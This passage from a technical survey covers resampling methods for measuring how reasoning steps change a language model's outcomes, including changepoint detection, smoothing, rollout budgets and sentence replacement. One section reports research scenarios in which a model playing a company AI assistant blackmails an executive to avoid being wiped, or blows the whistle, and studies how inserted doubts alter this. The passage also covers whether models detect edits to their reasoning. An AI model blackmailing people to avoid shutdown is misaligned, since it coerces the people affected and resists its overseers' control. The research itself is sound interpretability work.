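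N is the number of rollouts in the segment, and K is the number of successes. Splitting a segment never makes the fit worse, so the algorithm adds a fixed penalty for every boundary and finds the division with the lowest total. A segment must contain at least two prefixes.

Suppose the observed rate is 50% before a step and 60% after it, with 50 rollouts per prefix. Placing a boundary at the step raises the log-likelihood by about 5 with 10 prefixes on each side and by about 13 with 25. The penalty for adding a boundary was 6 for most of the datasets, so the algorithm would add one only in the second case. In simulations with random noise, it found a jump of this size 54% of the time with 10 prefixes per side and 96% of the time with 25.

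For each model and dataset, Du and colleagues chose the penalty by simulating 1,000 traces with constant values. From a list of penalties, they used the smallest one that produced a boundary in no more than 2% of these traces. Long traces needed a higher penalty because they have more places where a false boundary can occur.

The next stage checks the size of each jump. For the segment on each side of the boundary, the software assumes that every success rate is equally likely before seeing the data. Given K successes in N rollouts, the plausible rates then follow a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + K and 1 + N − K. The software draws 100,000 pairs of rates, one from each segment's distribution, and keeps the boundary if the 95% interval for their difference excludes zero and at least 95% of the pairs differ by more than 0.1. When the rates are near 0.5, the measured jump has to be at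 least about 0.13 to pass with 1,250 rollouts on each side, or about 0.26 with 50.

The last stage checks whether the jump belongs to a single step. The software moves the boundary along the two segments and notes every position where the loss is within 2 of the lowest. If more than one position qualifies, the researchers discard the boundary because they can't tell which step caused the change.

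When Du and colleagues scored agreement with the recorded answer, PELT found 17,310 boundaries. Of these, 10,061 had a jump above 0.1, and 7,563 of those also belonged to a single step. Du and colleagues call these steps *consequential*, and the median jump at them was about 0.31. In simulations of clean jumps that passed the last check, the method identified the exact step for 80% of jumps of 0.10 and 97% of jumps of 0.20.

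### How reliable the labels are

Du and colleagues used simulated traces, with lengths and values similar to the real ones, to compare this method with testing each step separately. To make the comparison fair, they used both methods to test for advantages larger than 0.1. The ranges below cover four setups: three sizes of the Qwen3 model with its reasoning mode off, and the smallest with it on.

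| Method | Finds a jump of 0.15 | Finds a jump of 0.20 | Finds a jump of 0.30 | Flat traces with a false label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changepoints | 46–54% | 73–77% | 96% | 0.01–0.04% |
| Separate tests | 18–19% | 38–42% | 81–82% | 14–25% |
| Separate tests, corrected | at most 1.3% | at most 4.8% | at most 33% | at most 0.2% |

When the separate tests were loosened enough to find as many jumps as the changepoint method, they produced false labels in around half of all flat traces. The changepoint method misses about half of the jumps of 0.15, so an unlabeled step may have had a moderate effect.

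The true effects of steps in real traces are unknown, so Du and colleagues checked each method's findings on held-out data. They randomly split the 50 rollouts from every prefix into two halves, selected steps using one half and tested them on the other. Between 97% and 99% of the steps chosen by the changepoint method passed on the second half, and their estimated effects shrank by no more than 7%. Only 10% to 36% of the steps flagged by separate tests passed, and their estimated effects shrank by 41% to 85%. The direction of the effect agreed between halves for 51% to 69% of these steps, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

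This is strong evidence that the labels reflect real changes in value. It doesn't show that the method attributes those changes to the right steps, because both halves come from the same trace. If the value rose gradually and the method attributed the whole rise to one step, the second half would confirm the rise without revealing the mistake.

Du and colleagues found this weakness in simulations. The method labelled a step as consequential in 81% of traces when the value rose or fell steadily over 5 steps, and in 67% when it did so over 10. For example, if each of 5 steps raises the value by 0.08, none is consequential by the study's definition, but the method may attribute most of the total rise of 0.40 to one of them.

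The real traces also drifted somewhat. A test for trends within segments was positive for 10.6% to 15.2% of segments, compared with the 5% expected from chance. A search for longer gradual changes flagged between 2% and 13% of traces, depending on the setup and scoring. The highest figure was for the model with reasoning mode on, which wrote the longest traces. Labels in long reasoning traces therefore need more caution. The method's power was still highest there, because long flat stretches provide more rollouts to pool.

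Other departures from the model matter less. If the value changes for 3 to 5 steps and then returns, the method usually labels both the change and the return, which is reasonable. It can't label a change that lasts for a single prefix, because segments must contain at least two prefixes. Such changes were rare, at less than 0.5% of the number of consequential steps.

### Smoothing between forking points

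Researchers may want the whole curve of outcomes instead of a list of important steps. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) presents a method to recover this curve from few rollouts. An AI agent called Silico carried out the research and wrote the paper's first draft under human direction.

The experiment used 100 multiple-choice questions and two models with 8 billion parameters. One was an ordinary chat model, resampled at every token, and the other was a reasoning model, resampled at every sentence. The estimate at each position came from sampling n rollouts from every next token with a probability of at least 5% and weighting each token's results by its probability. Estimates with n = 200 served as the reference for judging those with fewer rollouts.

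They first tested how the noise depends on n. For two questions, they collected 1,000 rollouts, divided them into separate groups of equal size and measured the total variation distance between the groups' outcome distributions. If the noise comes only from independent draws, it should shrink in proportion to 1/√n, which gives a slope of −1/2 on a log-log plot. The measured slope was −0.49 for these two questions, and the slopes for the full set were between −0.46 and −0.48.

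Independent rollouts from the same prefix should behave this way by design, so the result mainly confirms that nothing else, such as the software, was adding noise. The shape of the curves is more informative. As n increased, most of the jaggedness disappeared, leaving long stretches that were flat or changed slowly, with sharp changes at a few forking points. Most small ups and downs in a curve based on 20 or 30 rollouts are therefore probably noise rather than effects of individual tokens.

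The smoothing method relies on this shape. It uses PELT to find the forking points, this time with counts for every answer. It then averages the counts from neighbouring positions, but never across a forking point, and gives closer positions more weight to allow for slow drift between forking points. To choose the penalty and the averaging width, it repeatedly hides a fifth of the rollouts and finds the settings that best predict them.

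The table shows the gain for the chat model. A gain of 5 means that the smoothed estimates were about as accurate as raw estimates from five times as many rollouts.

| n | Gain when resampling every token | Gain when resampling every fourth token |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22.1 | 5.0 |
| 30 | 7.3 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 1.6 | 1.0 |

For the reasoning model, resampled by sentence, the gains were 4.9, 3.1 and 1.1. Smoothing reduces noise but adds some error, because neighbouring positions don't have exactly the same distribution. When n is large, there is little noise left to remove, so the gain disappears. The gain is greatest for closely spaced positions, which provide more neighbours to average.

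Resampling fewer positions also saves rollouts. With a fixed budget and no smoothing, wider spacing gave a more accurate curve overall because each position got more rollouts. With smoothing, it made little difference whether the researchers reduced n or the number of positions.

Near forking points, however, wide spacing made the error much larger. At n = 30, the error within 10 tokens of a fork rose from 0.067 when resampling every 4 tokens to 0.094 at every 8 and 0.159 at every 16. Beyond that it hardly increased, because the method was already missing the fork. Also, if a researcher resamples only every tenth sentence, the difference between two consecutive values is the combined effect of ten sentences, and their individual effects can't be separated.

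Smoothing was least useful at the largest forks. It improved the estimates near forks where the distribution changed by at least 0.10, but the improvement vanished at a threshold of 0.15, and at 0.20 the raw data were slightly better. This may be because placing a boundary even one token too early or too late mixes rollouts from two very different distributions. Finding the boundaries still matters, since smoothing without them blurred the forks and, in one example, raised the error from 0.009 to 0.272.

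The method's uncertainty intervals were also too narrow. The 90% intervals contained the true value only 48% to 64% of the time. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow and colleagues therefore recommend using only the estimates themselves. A researcher who needs an error bar for one step should calculate it from the raw counts.

The experiments covered only short texts with at most five possible outcomes. Continuations stopped at 400 tokens for the chat model and 1,536 for the reasoning model, well short of the mathematics traces that Bogdan and colleagues studied. Longer traces might have longer flat stretches, which would make smoothing more effective, or more gradual drift, which would make it less effective.

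The software is also worth checking with either method. The ruptures library, which provides PELT, replaces a custom cost function with ordinary least squares without warning if the code doesn't define the function in the expected way. A penalty chosen for one cost function can produce a very different number of segments with the other.

### How many rollouts to use

Between 30 and 50 rollouts per prefix are usually enough to rank the steps in a trace if the researcher also uses changepoints or smoothing. This finds nearly all isolated jumps of 0.30 and about three quarters of those of 0.20, but it can't reliably order steps with smaller effects. If the budget is too small, it is better to use fewer rollouts per prefix than to skip steps, because skipping can miss a fork. Ranking by raw advantages is risky in a long trace, since noise may determine which steps rank highest.

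Showing that one particular step had an effect takes more rollouts, but only from two prefixes. If the smallest effect of interest is 0.10 and the value is near 0.5, the researcher needs about 400 rollouts from each prefix. Showing that an advantage exceeds 0.10 when it is really 0.20 takes a similar number, because the gap is again 0.10. If the researcher found the step by searching the trace, these rollouts should be new, because the step may have stood out partly by chance in the earlier ones. For five candidate steps, a simple correction for multiple tests raises the number to about 580 per prefix. Sampling the prefixes on either side as well would show whether the change was sudden or part of a gradual rise.

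Averages over a class of steps, such as all sentences that express doubt, call for a different design. Suppose a researcher measures m such steps, each in a different trace, with n rollouts before and n after each step. The average advantage then has a variance of approximately:

[variance of the true advantages + 2V(1 − V)/n] / m

For a fixed number of rollouts, the standard error of the average advantage is smallest when n, the number of rollouts before and after each step, is 1 and m, the number of steps, is as large as possible. Suppose the true advantages have a standard deviation of 0.10, the success rate V is 0.5, and the budget allows 500 rollouts before the steps and 500 after. Measuring 10 steps with n = 50 gives a standard error of about 0.045. Measuring 500 steps with n = 1 gives about 0.032 and covers many more traces, but generating those traces takes somewhat more computation.

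Macar and colleagues used this design to study how a model decides whether to invite a job applicant to an interview. For each version of a résumé, they generated 500 traces and sampled a single rollout from each sentence. They grouped the sentences about each résumé into 32 clusters by meaning and averaged the change in the rate of "yes" decisions within each cluster. A single rollout gives almost no information about one sentence, but the errors cancel over hundreds of similar ones. Averaging works for the advantage because its estimate is unbiased even when n is 1, but it wouldn't work for the KL divergence, which is either zero or infinite when each distribution consists of one rollout.

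An average can still hide sentences that help in some traces and hurt in others. Sentences from the same trace address the same problem and often share a prefix, so researchers should treat each trace, not each sentence, as an independent observation when calculating error bars.

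## Choosing the step and its replacement

More rollouts make an estimate more precise, but what it measures depends on where the researcher cuts the trace, which sampling settings they use, and what they count as a different step. Two careful studies of the same trace can disagree because they made different choices.

### Tokens, sentences, paragraphs and actions

Advantages add up along a trace, so the advantage of a longer unit is the sum of the advantages of the steps within it, and it doesn't show how much each step contributed. For example, if a paragraph contains a mistake that lowers the chance of the right answer by 30 percentage points and a correction that restores it, the paragraph's advantage is zero.

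Resampling individual tokens gives the most detail, and it sometimes reveals an effect in an unexpected place. In an arithmetic problem from Bigelow and colleagues, the model had just written "weekly consumption". If it then opened a parenthesis, the most common final answer was $3,528, while the word "by" most often led to $504. Both answers were wrong, and the parenthesis only introduced a detail that the solution didn't need. Resampling whole sentences could have shown that this sentence mattered, but not that the answer depended on the parenthesis.

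Bogdan and colleagues chose sentences as their unit of analysis because single tokens rarely express a complete thought and paragraphs can mix several reasoning steps. However, sentence boundaries can be hard to detect. One of the most influential sentences in the résumé study by Macar and colleagues was "He has a B.", which raised the chance of an interview by 2 points. The software had probably mistaken the full stop in a degree such as "B.A." for the end of a sentence.

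Du and colleagues split traces at blank lines, which gave dozens to somewhat over 100 steps per trace with the models' reasoning mode off, and hundreds to over 1,000 with it on. A much smaller share of steps was consequential with reasoning mode on, but the share depends on the number of steps. Three consequential steps are 3% of a 100-step trace and 0.5% of a 600-step trace, so the number of consequential steps per trace is easier to compare.

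An agent often writes reasoning before it calls a tool. If the researcher treats the reasoning and the call as one step, they attribute the whole effect to that step. If they treat them as separate steps, they may attribute nearly all of the effect to the reasoning, because the call only carries out what the agent has already decided.

The unit can also be something the agent reads. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) deletes one of the ten documents that a search returned and replays the run from that point with the other nine. It repeats this for every document at every search step. It attributes any later change in the agent's behaviour to the missing document, but this is only safe if replaying with all ten documents reproduces the original run exactly. Otherwise, the comparison needs many replays both with and without the document.

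### Decoding settings

Temperature changes the advantage even when the text stays the same. In an earlier example, a model wrote a helpful step 80% of the time, and its success rate was 70% after that step and 50% after any other, so the step's advantage was 0.04. Suppose the step is a single token with one alternative. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the token's probability from 80% to about 94%. If the two success rates stay the same, the advantage falls to about 0.01. At temperature 0, the model always writes the token, so the advantage is zero.

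The leave-one-out effect is 0.20 at both higher temperatures, so it is less sensitive to temperature in this example. In practice, the success rates also change, because the temperature applies to every later token. Researchers should therefore report the settings with the result.

The settings for the base trace also matter. Bigelow and colleagues studied base traces in which the model always took the most probable token, then drew the continuations at random. None of their base traces could therefore have gone wrong because the model drew an unlikely token. A developer investigating a real failure should use the trace as it occurred.

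### Weighting alternative tokens

When the unit is a token, the researcher can list the alternatives instead of waiting for them to come up. At each position, Bigelow and colleagues took up to ten tokens that each had a probability of at least 5%, and sampled 30 continuations from each. They called the method Forking Paths Analysis. To get the outcome distribution at a position, they weight the results for each token by its probability:

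outcome distribution = Σ (probability of token w) × (outcome distribution after w)

In one physics question, when the model was about to state an acceleration, it gave the token 9 a probability of 54% and the token 8 a probability of 29%. Results after 9 therefore get a weight of 0.54, and results after 8 get a weight of 0.29. The model wrote 9.8, although its equation in the previous sentence gave the correct answer, 8.9.

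Ordinary resampling would give the same distribution on average, but with very few rollouts for the less likely tokens. Getting 30 continuations after a token with a probability of 5% would take about 600 rollouts. Because each alternative has its own results, a researcher can also compare two particular tokens or calculate the leave-one-out effect directly. However, the method leaves out tokens with a probability below 5%, so it misses rare forks.

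The published formula also weights each continuation by its probability, which seems to be a mistake if the continuations are random draws. Likely continuations already come up more often, so the weighting counts their probability twice. If the tokens in one 100-token continuation have a typical probability of 0.90 and those in another 0.85, the first gets about 300 times as much weight as the second. A plain average of the 30 continuations is the better estimate.

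### Replacing a sentence with a different meaning

A sentence has far too many possible wordings to list, and many of them mean the same thing. Bogdan and colleagues therefore resample from just before the sentence and keep only the rollouts whose new sentence has a different meaning. If Sᵢ is the recorded sentence and Tᵢ is the one the model writes in its place, the formula is:

counterfactual importance = KL divergence from p(answer | Tᵢ differs from Sᵢ) to p(answer | Sᵢ)

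The first distribution comes from the rollouts that remain after filtering, and the second from 100 rollouts that start after the recorded sentence. To compare meanings, Bogdan and colleagues use a small language model to convert each sentence into a list of 384 numbers. The *cosine similarity* of two lists is close to 1 when the sentences are similar in meaning. They count two sentences as different if their similarity is below 0.8, the median for all pairs of original and resampled sentences in their data.

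With a median threshold, half of all replacements count as different by definition. If most replacements in a dataset were close paraphrases, some of the "different" ones would still express the same idea. The threshold also depends on the similarity model. Macar and colleagues used the median from another model, so the same pair of sentences could count as different in one study and similar in the other. These models can also give a high similarity to two sentences that differ only in a number or the word "not", even though that difference may decide the answer.

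The choice of replacements can matter a great deal. Suppose 90% of rollouts that continue from a sentence reach the recorded answer, and a researcher samples 100 replacements for that sentence. Of the 60 replacements whose similarity to the original is above 0.9, 54 lead to the recorded answer, as do 20 of the 25 between 0.7 and 0.9, but only 6 of the 15 below 0.7.

| Replacements kept | Number | Reach the recorded answer | Effect of the sentence |
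|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 80% | 10 points |
| Similarity below 0.9 | 40 | 65% | 25 points |
| Similarity below 0.7 | 15 | 40% | 50 points |

Each of these effects compares the sentence with a different set of alternatives, so none of them is wrong. A researcher who reports only one should at least check whether the ranking of the steps changes at other thresholds.

The comparison is also uneven, because one side contains a single wording and the other contains every replacement with a different meaning. If the recorded sentence was worded unusually well, its importance would include the effect of the wording. To measure the effect of the idea, a researcher could instead take the rollouts that start before the sentence and compare those with a similar replacement to those with a different one. This takes no extra rollouts, and it averages over the wordings the model would naturally use.

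A replacement can differ in meaning from the original sentence and still be the same kind of step. Bogdan and colleagues found that sentences expressing uncertainty often had replacements with a different meaning, but most of these replacements also expressed uncertainty. The importance of a sentence such as "Wait, I made a mistake" therefore mostly reflects the effect of raising that particular doubt instead of another, rather than the effect of raising any doubt at all. Replacements for planning sentences were more often a different kind of sentence.

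When nearly every replacement is similar to the original step, few rollouts remain. This happened most with calculations and restatements of the problem, where the earlier text largely determines what comes next. If only 5 of 100 replacements differ and the success rate after them is near 50%, the standard error of that rate is about 0.22.

To find more replacements, the researcher can have the model write only the next sentence 1,000 times and then continue from just the 50 or so that differ from the original. At 29 tokens per sentence, the search generates about as many tokens as seven of Bogdan and colleagues' full traces. But if the model writes something different only 5% of the time, even a large effect does little to explain why the model usually behaves as it does.

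### Ideas that come back

Replacing a sentence often doesn't remove its idea from the rest of the trace. The prompt and the earlier steps that led to the idea are still there, and they can lead to it again a few sentences later.

In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) show this with simple addition. They had an open model add two three-digit numbers step by step, changed a digit in one of the steps, and let the model continue. They labelled 60 continuations by hand. In 73.3% of them, the model explicitly corrected the error, and in another 23.3% it reached the right sum without mentioning the error. Only 3.3% carried the error through to the final answer. The model could still see the original numbers, so it could easily recover the correct digit.

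Models can also recover on tasks other than arithmetic. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) disrupted models' reasoning in seven ways on mathematics, science and logic tasks, and the models generally recovered.

Even when the later steps stay fixed, they may already contain the idea removed from the changed step. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports four ways of changing a single step while leaving the rest of the reasoning intact, including deleting the step, replacing it with filler such as "Let me think...", and paraphrasing it. The outcomes were highly correlated, even though paraphrasing, unlike deletion, keeps the step's meaning. The surrounding steps probably made up for much of what was missing.

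If an idea returns after its first mention is replaced, the advantage and counterfactual importance of that mention are correctly small, because the mention made little difference. But a researcher may want to know whether the idea itself matters, wherever it appears.

### Removing an idea from the whole trace

Macar and colleagues introduced two measures for this. *Resilience* is the number of times the researcher has to resample before the idea stops reappearing. Their algorithm cuts the trace before the target sentence, generates a new continuation and finds the sentence in it most similar to the target. If the similarity is above the median, the algorithm cuts the text at that sentence, resamples from there and adds 1 to the count. It stops when no new sentence is similar enough, or when it reaches a set limit.

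*Counterfactual++ importance* measures the effect on the outcome when the idea is completely absent. It uses the same KL divergence as before, but the first distribution now includes only rollouts in which neither the replacement nor any later sentence resembles the target:

counterfactual++ importance = KL divergence from p(outcome | no Tⱼ resembles Sᵢ, for all j ≥ i) to p(outcome | Sᵢ)

The resilience algorithm therefore redraws each recurrence, while this formula selects finished rollouts in which the idea never returns, and the two methods can give very different answers. Macar and colleagues use the resilience analysis to identify those rollouts, so the selection may apply to texts that already include redrawn sentences.

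The algorithm also has two weaknesses. The first is that it cuts at the closest match instead of the earliest one. If the idea returns in sentence 12 and more clearly in sentence 20, the algorithm resamples from sentence 20 and leaves sentence 12 in place. Cutting at the earliest match would avoid this.

The other weakness is that long continuations offer more chances for a false match. If an unrelated sentence has a 1% chance of passing the similarity threshold, a continuation of 20 sentences has an 18% chance of at least one false match, and one of 100 sentences has a 63% chance. Ideas near the start of a trace can therefore seem more resilient than they are. Comparing sentences at similar positions would reduce the problem.

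### Why selecting on later text can mislead

Suppose a model can solve a problem with geometry or algebra. It uses each half the time, and only geometry leads to the recorded answer. The recorded trace contains the sentence "A diagram would help", which has no effect on which method the model uses, so the chance of the recorded answer is 50% with or without the sentence.

Now suppose the model mentions a diagram later in 90% of the geometry rollouts and 10% of the algebra rollouts. Of 100 rollouts started just before the sentence, 50 use geometry, and 5 of those never mention a diagram. The other 50 use algebra, and 45 of those never mention one. If the researcher keeps only the 50 rollouts that never mention a diagram, 5 of them reach the recorded answer. The sentence then seems to raise the chance of that answer from 10% to 50%, even though it has no effect.

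The selection has mostly removed rollouts that used geometry. A medical trial would have the same problem if it compared people who took a painkiller with untreated people who never later asked for one. The untreated group would be mostly people who weren't in much pain. Counterfactual++ importance also applies the selection to only one side of the comparison.

Redrawing avoids the error in this example. When a geometry rollout mentions a diagram, the researcher cuts it there and the model writes another sentence. The model has already chosen geometry by that point, so it still reaches the recorded answer, and the overall chance of that answer remains 50%. The ordinary filter in counterfactual importance also avoids the error, because it depends only on the replacement sentence and not on anything that follows.

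If the algorithm always cuts at the earliest recurrence, redrawing shows what the model would do if it could never write the idea. That is a clear causal question, but the situation may be very unnatural. A model with a 95% chance of expressing an idea at each of five points would leave it out at all five about three times in ten million. The redrawn text would contain several unlikely sentences in a row, and the outcome may partly reflect how strange the text is.

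### Inserting a chosen sentence

A researcher can also add an idea, rather than remove one, and see whether the model changes its decision. Macar and colleagues compared ways of doing this in two scenarios. In the blackmail scenario, a model plays an AI assistant at a fictional company. It reads emails saying that an executive will wipe it at 5 pm, and others revealing that the executive is having an affair. The whistleblowing scenario also gives the model private information that it could expose.

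The researchers inserted sentences that might make the model reconsider, such as doubts, ethical concerns or suggestions to pause. They wrote some themselves and took others from another model's reasoning or from the same model's reasoning in a different trace. The rest, which are the only ones that count as on-policy, came from resampling. The model generated a batch of possible next sentences at the chosen point, and the researchers kept those with the intended meaning.

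The off-policy insertions had almost no effect on the rates of blackmail and whistleblowing. Resampled sentences had much larger effects, and some eliminated the behaviour. The researchers first tested the five most important positions in each trace, and randomly chosen positions gave a similar pattern.

Macar and colleagues also examined the 128 characters on each side of every insertion, usually a sentence or two. They recorded whether the model ignored the inserted sentence, acknowledged it but kept to its plan, or changed its plan.

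| What the model did | Resampled sentence | Handwritten | From the same model, other trace | From another model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail: ignored it | 11.4% | 24.5% | 27.6% | 26.1% |
| Blackmail: acknowledged it | 21.1% | 10.7% | 10.3% | 9.7% |
| Blackmail: changed its plan | 67.4% | 64.7% | 62.0% | 64.2% |
| Whistleblowing: ignored it | 7.1% | 14.0% | 17.8% | 25.7% |
| Whistleblowing: acknowledged it | 5.5% | 7.5% | 4.5% | 3.8% |
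| Whistleblowing: changed its plan | 87.4% | 78.5% | 77.8% | 70.5% |

The model ignored resampled sentences less often than the other sentences in both scenarios. In the blackmail scenario, however, the difference was mostly that it acknowledged them more often, and it changed its plan only slightly more. The local changes are therefore weaker evidence for resampling than the effects on the final decision.

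The pattern was different in mathematics, where resampled sentences had no local effect in 32.3% of cases, the highest share of the four, while handwritten ones had none in only 9.2%. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context. A handwritten "check the sign" can be useful in almost any calculation, so off-policy text doesn't always have weak effects.

### Why off-policy sentences may have weak effects

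In a 2026 presentation, Macar and colleagues suggest that a model may ignore an inserted sentence because it is "not me" or "not relevant". The evidence mostly supports the second explanation, because sentences from the same model's other traces had effects about as weak as those from other models, even though they were in the model's own style.

In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) warned four open models that someone might have altered the reasoning and asked whether anyone had. The models usually did only slightly better than chance, and no better than chance without the warning. They detected changes to another model's reasoning about as well as changes to their own.

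When the researchers told the models that they had inserted an irrelevant step, the models located it between 42.5% and 89.5% of the time on one set of questions. They detected a deleted or paraphrased step in only a few percent of cases.

Some models notice replaced text better than others. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers tested 14 models on the same existing conversations after replacing some of the assistant's replies with text from another source. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.80 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the researchers simply asked the models to continue the conversation, only Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever pointed out the replacement.

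A model may still react to an edit without mentioning it. In one experiment, Kang and colleagues changed a digit in the model's internal calculations instead of the text. The model mostly gave the sum that followed from the new digit when they made the change in layers 5 to 19, and the original sum when they made it in earlier or later layers. They suggest that the early layers detect the inconsistency and that the model then relies on other information. An edit could therefore weaken the dependence it is meant to measure.

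### Whether selection explains the difference

One could object that a model expresses doubt when it is already about to change course. The resampled sentence would then be a sign of the change, not its cause.

This can't happen between rollouts from the same prefix. The model's next-token probabilities depend only on the preceding text, so it has no hidden intention that the choice of sentence could reveal. But this holds only if the researcher judges the inserted sentence alone. Choosing a whole continuation because it sounds doubtful would bring back the problem of selecting on later text.

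The objection is stronger when the experiment covers many prefixes, because researchers can write a doubt for any position but can resample one only where the model sometimes produces it. Suppose a doubt lowers the chance of blackmail by 40 percentage points at half the positions, and nothing changes the decision at the other half. If the model writes doubts only where the decision can still change, resampled doubts lower the chance of blackmail by an average of 40 points. Handwritten doubts inserted at every position lower it by an average of 20 points, even if they work just as well as resampled ones where the decision can change.

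Choosing positions at random doesn't make the comparison between handwritten and resampled sentences fair, because resampling still succeeds only where the model produces the required sentence. A fairer test would insert the handwritten sentences only at the positions where resampling succeeded, and give each position the same weight in both averages. If most of the difference between the averages disappeared, it would have come from the positions rather than from whether the sentences were handwritten or resampled.

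Resampled and handwritten sentences also differ in what they express. In one trace, the model speculates that the executive's lover might have a passcode, and the resampled sentence is "However, that's speculative." A handwritten sentence in another trace, "Actually, I'm not sure about this," follows a plain fact from an email, so it is unclear what the model should doubt. Macar and colleagues also had an AI agent write insertions using the model's token probabilities, but these still had weaker effects than resampled sentences. This suggests that a sentence has to respond to the reasoning before it as well as be likely.

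Resampling is therefore better for studying doubts that the model raises itself. To study how the model would respond to an idea it never produces, the researcher has to write the sentence. Inserting an equally unexpected but irrelevant sentence at the same position would then give a baseline for how much of the effect comes from the interruption alone.

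## What experiments on reasoning text have found

Researchers have resampled reasoning about mathematics problems, exam questions, moral judgements and job applicants. In mathematics, a few steps often account for most of the change in a trace's expected outcome. In several other tasks, the outcome shifts gradually or hardly changes. The table lists the main experiments. The models tested are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so the numbers may not hold for the strongest current models.

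| Experiment | Model | Traces | Rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven tasks, by token (2024) | GPT-3.5 | about 30 per task | 30 per alternative token |
| Mathematics, by sentence (2025) | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 20 | 100 per sentence |
| Mathematics, by paragraph (2026) | Qwen3-1.7B, 4B and 8B | 1,800 per model | 50 per step |
| The same, reasoning mode on (2026) | Qwen3-1.7B | 731 | 50 per step |
| Moral judgements (2026) | Qwen3-1.7B | 200 | 50 per step |
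| Blackmail (2025) | four open models | 20 per model | 100 per sentence |
| Hinted exam questions (2025) | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 40 | 100 per sentence |
| Résumés (2025) | Qwen3-8B | 16,000 | 1 per sentence |

### Answers that depend on one token

In 2024 Bigelow and colleagues tested whether single tokens could decide an answer. GPT-3.5 usually wrote only a short chain of thought, so they could resample at every token. The tasks ranged from following a series of coin flips to writing a story with one of two given endings.

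One question involved an American actress born on June 19, 1972. At the start, the most likely final answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney. At the 34th token, the model wrote the name of Mia Sara instead, who was born on the same day in 1967. Almost every continuation from there ended with Mia Sara. The model's later reasoning contained another false statement, about a film, but the answer had settled by then.

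The table shows how many traces had at least one changepoint and the average *survival rate*, the estimated chance that random sampling would get through the whole trace without drawing a token that greatly changes the likely outcome.

| Task | Traces with a changepoint | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | 0% | 0.20 |
| Joining the last letters of names | 63% | 0.30 |
| Mathematics, multiple choice (AQuA) | 30% | 0.33 |
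| Mathematics, open answer (GSM8K) | 27% | 0.18 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 43% | 0.13 |
| Questions that combine several facts (HotpotQA) | 32% | 0.26 |
| Stories | 7% | 0.27 |

The two columns measure different things. A changepoint is a lasting shift along the recorded trace, whereas survival also depends on tokens that the model could have written but didn't. Small risks at each token compound, so the survival rate would be only 22% if 1% of the probability at each of 150 tokens went to alternatives that change the answer.

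However, the survival rates are probably too low. The published method weights each continuation by its probability, so one or two of the 30 continuations can dominate an estimate. Suppose 80% of continuations lead to one particular answer, whichever token comes next. If each estimate effectively rests on one continuation, two tokens will appear to lead to different answers 32% of the time. This may be why the coin-flip task has a survival rate of 0.20 but no changepoints. The changepoint results are more trustworthy because a changepoint has to persist over many tokens.

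### Planning and doubt in mathematics

Bogdan and colleagues studied sentences instead of tokens, and a model trained to reason instead of GPT-3.5. They used another language model to sort the sentences by function. About 33% were calculations, 20% recalled facts, 16% made plans and 14% expressed uncertainty, a category that includes backtracking such as "Wait, I made a mistake earlier". They left out sentences that came after the model had settled on an answer, meaning that more than 98% of rollouts gave the same answer.

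Planning and uncertainty steps had higher average counterfactual importance than calculation and fact retrieval steps. Self-checks ranked lower, and statements of the final answer ranked lowest. The pattern was similar in a second model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, on the same ten problems. This suggests that the result doesn't depend on one model, but it provides little evidence about other problems.

One trace illustrates why a plan can matter more than the calculations that follow it. The problem was to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first calculated 20, counting four binary digits for each of the five base-16 digits. But the first 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three, so the correct answer is 19. The chance of a correct answer fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model planned to convert the number to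 decimal and then to binary. The conversion took many more sentences, but the model usually carried it out correctly after stating this plan.

Bogdan and colleagues also measured how sentences affect later sentences. They compared rollouts that keep an earlier sentence with rollouts that replace it with a different one, measuring how often something similar to a later sentence from the original trace appears in each. In one trace, the model counts how many more 4s than 8s a printer needs for the page numbers of a 488-page book. It gets 187 − 98 = 89, then writes, "Wait, that seems quite a large difference." This remark raised the chance of several later checks by 25 to 32 percentage points.

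The model missed one 4 in the units place and answered 89 instead of 90. Late in its reasoning, it checked the hundreds place, which was already right. That check raised the chance of a closing sentence like the recorded one by 41 percentage points. It may have made the model more likely to keep the wrong answer, but a similarity measure might not distinguish a sentence that gives 89 from one that gives 90. Expressions of doubt can therefore greatly change what a model writes without making its answer more accurate.

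### Why the choice of problems matters

Bogdan and colleagues ran a model ten times on each of 1,000 problems and picked ten problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. They studied one correct and one incorrect trace for each.

This choice of problems makes large effects much more likely. The advantages in a trace add up to its final score minus its starting value. In a correct trace, they therefore total 0.50 if the model has a 50% chance of solving the problem, but almost nothing if it nearly always succeeds. Most steps have small effects even on the selected problems. A total of 0.50 spread over 144 sentences, the average length in this study, comes to about 0.003 per sentence.

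Selecting problems that the model solves about half the time is sensible for finding forks, because a researcher can't learn what separates success from failure if the model always succeeds. But this selection can't show how often reasoning contains forks in general, and it may affect which kinds of sentences rank highest. On such problems, the model may have both a good approach and a bad one available, as with the binary digits, in which case the choice of plan matters. The calculations might matter more on a problem with one obvious method and difficult arithmetic.

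Ten attempts also give only a rough estimate of the success rate. About 7% of problems with a true rate of 90% would fall within the selected range by chance. If the original 1,000 included many such problems, some of the ten selected problems may have been easier than they looked. A second round of attempts on the selected problems would have identified most of these.

The other studies selected their cases too. Macar and colleagues chose reasoning traces that ended in blackmail, exam questions on which a hint worked, and résumés that received mixed decisions. Their results show how influence works in those cases but provide little evidence of how common such cases are.

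### How often a step matters

Du and colleagues give a better idea of how often steps matter in ordinary reasoning, because they didn't select problems by success rate. They took 30 problems from each of six mathematics benchmarks, ranging from school word problems to the AIME, a difficult American competition, and generated ten responses to each problem.

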